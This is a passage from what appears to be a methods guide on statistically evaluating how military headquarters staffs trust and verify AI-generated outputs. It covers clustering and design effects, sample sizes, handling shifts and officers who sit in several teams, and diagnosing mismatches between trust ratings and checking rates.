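Surveying more people in the same headquarters adds little information. With an ICC of 0.2, surveying 60 people in each of the ten headquarters gives a design effect of 12.8, so the 600 respondents are equivalent to about 47 independent ones. Spreading the same 600 across 20 headquarters, with 30 in each, raises that to about 88. Ten headquarters can never provide the equivalent of more than 10 / 0.2 = 50 independent respondents, however many people answer.

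The same issue affects counts of AI outputs. In the second DASH sprint, two vendors' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. An error in how a tool handles a problem may make most of its solutions to that problem wrong. If the ICC for problems were also 0.2, the design effect would be 60.8, and one tool's 6,000 solutions would be equivalent to about 99 independent ones.

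Comparing two groups of headquarters, such as those that label AI text and those that don't, takes more of them. A rough formula is

headquarters per group = (16 / d²) × design effect / m

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The number 16 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a difference of half a standard deviation,

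(16 / 0.25) × 6.8 / 30 = 14.5

so the study needs 15 headquarters in each group, or 30 in all. With five in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation. The evaluator should repeat the calculation with other values, because the ICC is hard to know in advance. If it is 0.05, the original 300 people are worth 122, and if it is 0.4, they are worth 24.

Some measures, such as the reliance rate, provide only one number per headquarters, however many people work there. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether staffs with better shared knowledge perform better, and the true correlation is 0.35, the average that Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found for team cognition. The evaluator would need about 62 headquarters to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If a study of ten headquarters found a correlation of 0.35, the true value could plausibly be anywhere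 from −0.36 to 0.80.

### Shifts, replacements and people in several teams

Ten headquarters with two shifts each do not provide 20 independent cases, because both shifts in a headquarters work for the same commander with the same tools. The analysis should therefore group people by shift and shifts by headquarters. Comparing two shifts in the same headquarters is still useful because it removes the differences between headquarters. For example, the evaluator could label AI text for the day shift on some days and for the night shift on others. The shifts will talk at the handover, which will probably make the effect of labeling look smaller than it is.

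Replacements can change a section's average even if nobody changes their mind, as happened in the invented example when students stopped using the tool. The evaluator should report the average for everyone present and, separately, the change among people who stayed. Newcomers should be included because they may be the least likely to know who checks what. When they arrive, the evaluator can use a short form to ask what their predecessor told them about each tool.

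Some officers belong to several teams. A fire support officer might spend 70 percent of her time with the plans team and 30 percent with current operations. Counting her once in each would give her twice the influence of anyone else. A multiple-membership model divides her between the teams:

expected rating = overall average + 0.7 × plans effect + 0.3 × operations effect

If people in plans tend to rate a bot 1 point below the average and people in operations rate it 0.5 above, an officer who spends 70% of her time in plans and 30% in operations has an expected rating of 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.55, or about half a point below average. Time is an imperfect weight, because a ten-minute meeting with the commander may affect her opinion more than a whole day at her desk. If only a few officers split their time this way, it is simpler to run the analysis with and without them and see whether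 the conclusion changes.

### What one headquarters can show

Most evaluators will have access to only one headquarters, but one case is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. If a commander believes that the staff's reviews catch every AI error, a single error in a signed order that is traced to the AI proves otherwise. The brigade captains' account for the Modern War Institute similarly establishes that AI drafts of real staff orders can contain inverted phase lines, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

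An article in War on the Rocks proposes that the Pentagon designate one headquarters as a testbed for new staff designs built around AI. Comparing its performance before and after would give weak evidence, because the staff would also be gaining experience and might face different problems. Introducing a change to one section at a time would give stronger evidence. Suppose four sections start labelling AI text on different days, in random order. There are 24 possible orders, so if each section's checking rises only when its own labelling starts, the chance that the rises would match the order by coincidence is 1 in 24, or about 4 percent.

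Even then, the result would show only that labels worked in this headquarters, with this tool and this commander. To test whether it applies more widely, studying a second headquarters that differs in an important way, such as having a less experienced staff, would be better than spending another month in the first.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose a logistics section rates its trust in a march-time tool at 2.5 out of 7, but 70 percent of the tool's figures go into orders unchecked. The officers may have no time to check, or each may think that somebody else does it. Or they may not realise that the figures in their tables come from the tool. Interviews can identify the last problem. To test the effect of time, the evaluator could give the section an extra 30 minutes for a randomly chosen half of its products. If the officers check many more figures in those products, lack of time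 is a large part of the problem. If they don't, the evaluator can name one person to check each figure and see whether more figures get checked. A campaign to reduce trust in the tool would achieve little in any of these cases, because the officers already distrust it.

In the opposite case, an intelligence section rates its bot 6 out of 7 but verifies 90 percent of its claims. The officers may like the bot and simply be following the rules, or they may doubt it and rate it highly because the commander is enthusiastic. The evaluator can distinguish these cases by looking at how often the officers check claims when the rules don't require it. If they leave most of these claims unchecked, the high ratings are believable. If they check them as often as the required ones, the evaluator should collect new ratings that nobody can trace to individuals. The claims with required and optional checks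 must be similarly important, because even an officer who trusts the bot will check a figure that could get people killed.

In a third case, the staff check more claims but also publish more wrong ones. They verify 24 of the 40 machine-derived claims in their first order and publish one wrong claim. In their third order, they verify 32 of 40 and publish four. The increase in errors may well be due to chance, because a difference at least this large between two orders would occur more than a third of the time even if the underlying error rate had not changed. Otherwise, the tool may have become worse or the checks superficial.

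The evaluator can retest the tool on the problems used before the exercise. If it used to get 10 percent of them wrong and now gets 25 percent wrong, the tool has changed. To test the staff's checking, the evaluator can plant errors of equal difficulty in drafts early and late in the exercise. If the staff catch 8 of 10 early and 4 of 10 later, their checking has probably deteriorated, though 20 planted errors are too few to be sure. If neither the tool's error rate nor the staff's catch rate has changed, the evaluator should look at what kinds of errors the staff published. A tool can make as many mistakes as before but subtler ones, like those in the second DASH sprint. Staff who have learned to look for invented unit names may not notice that a plan depends on the wrong sensor for the weather.
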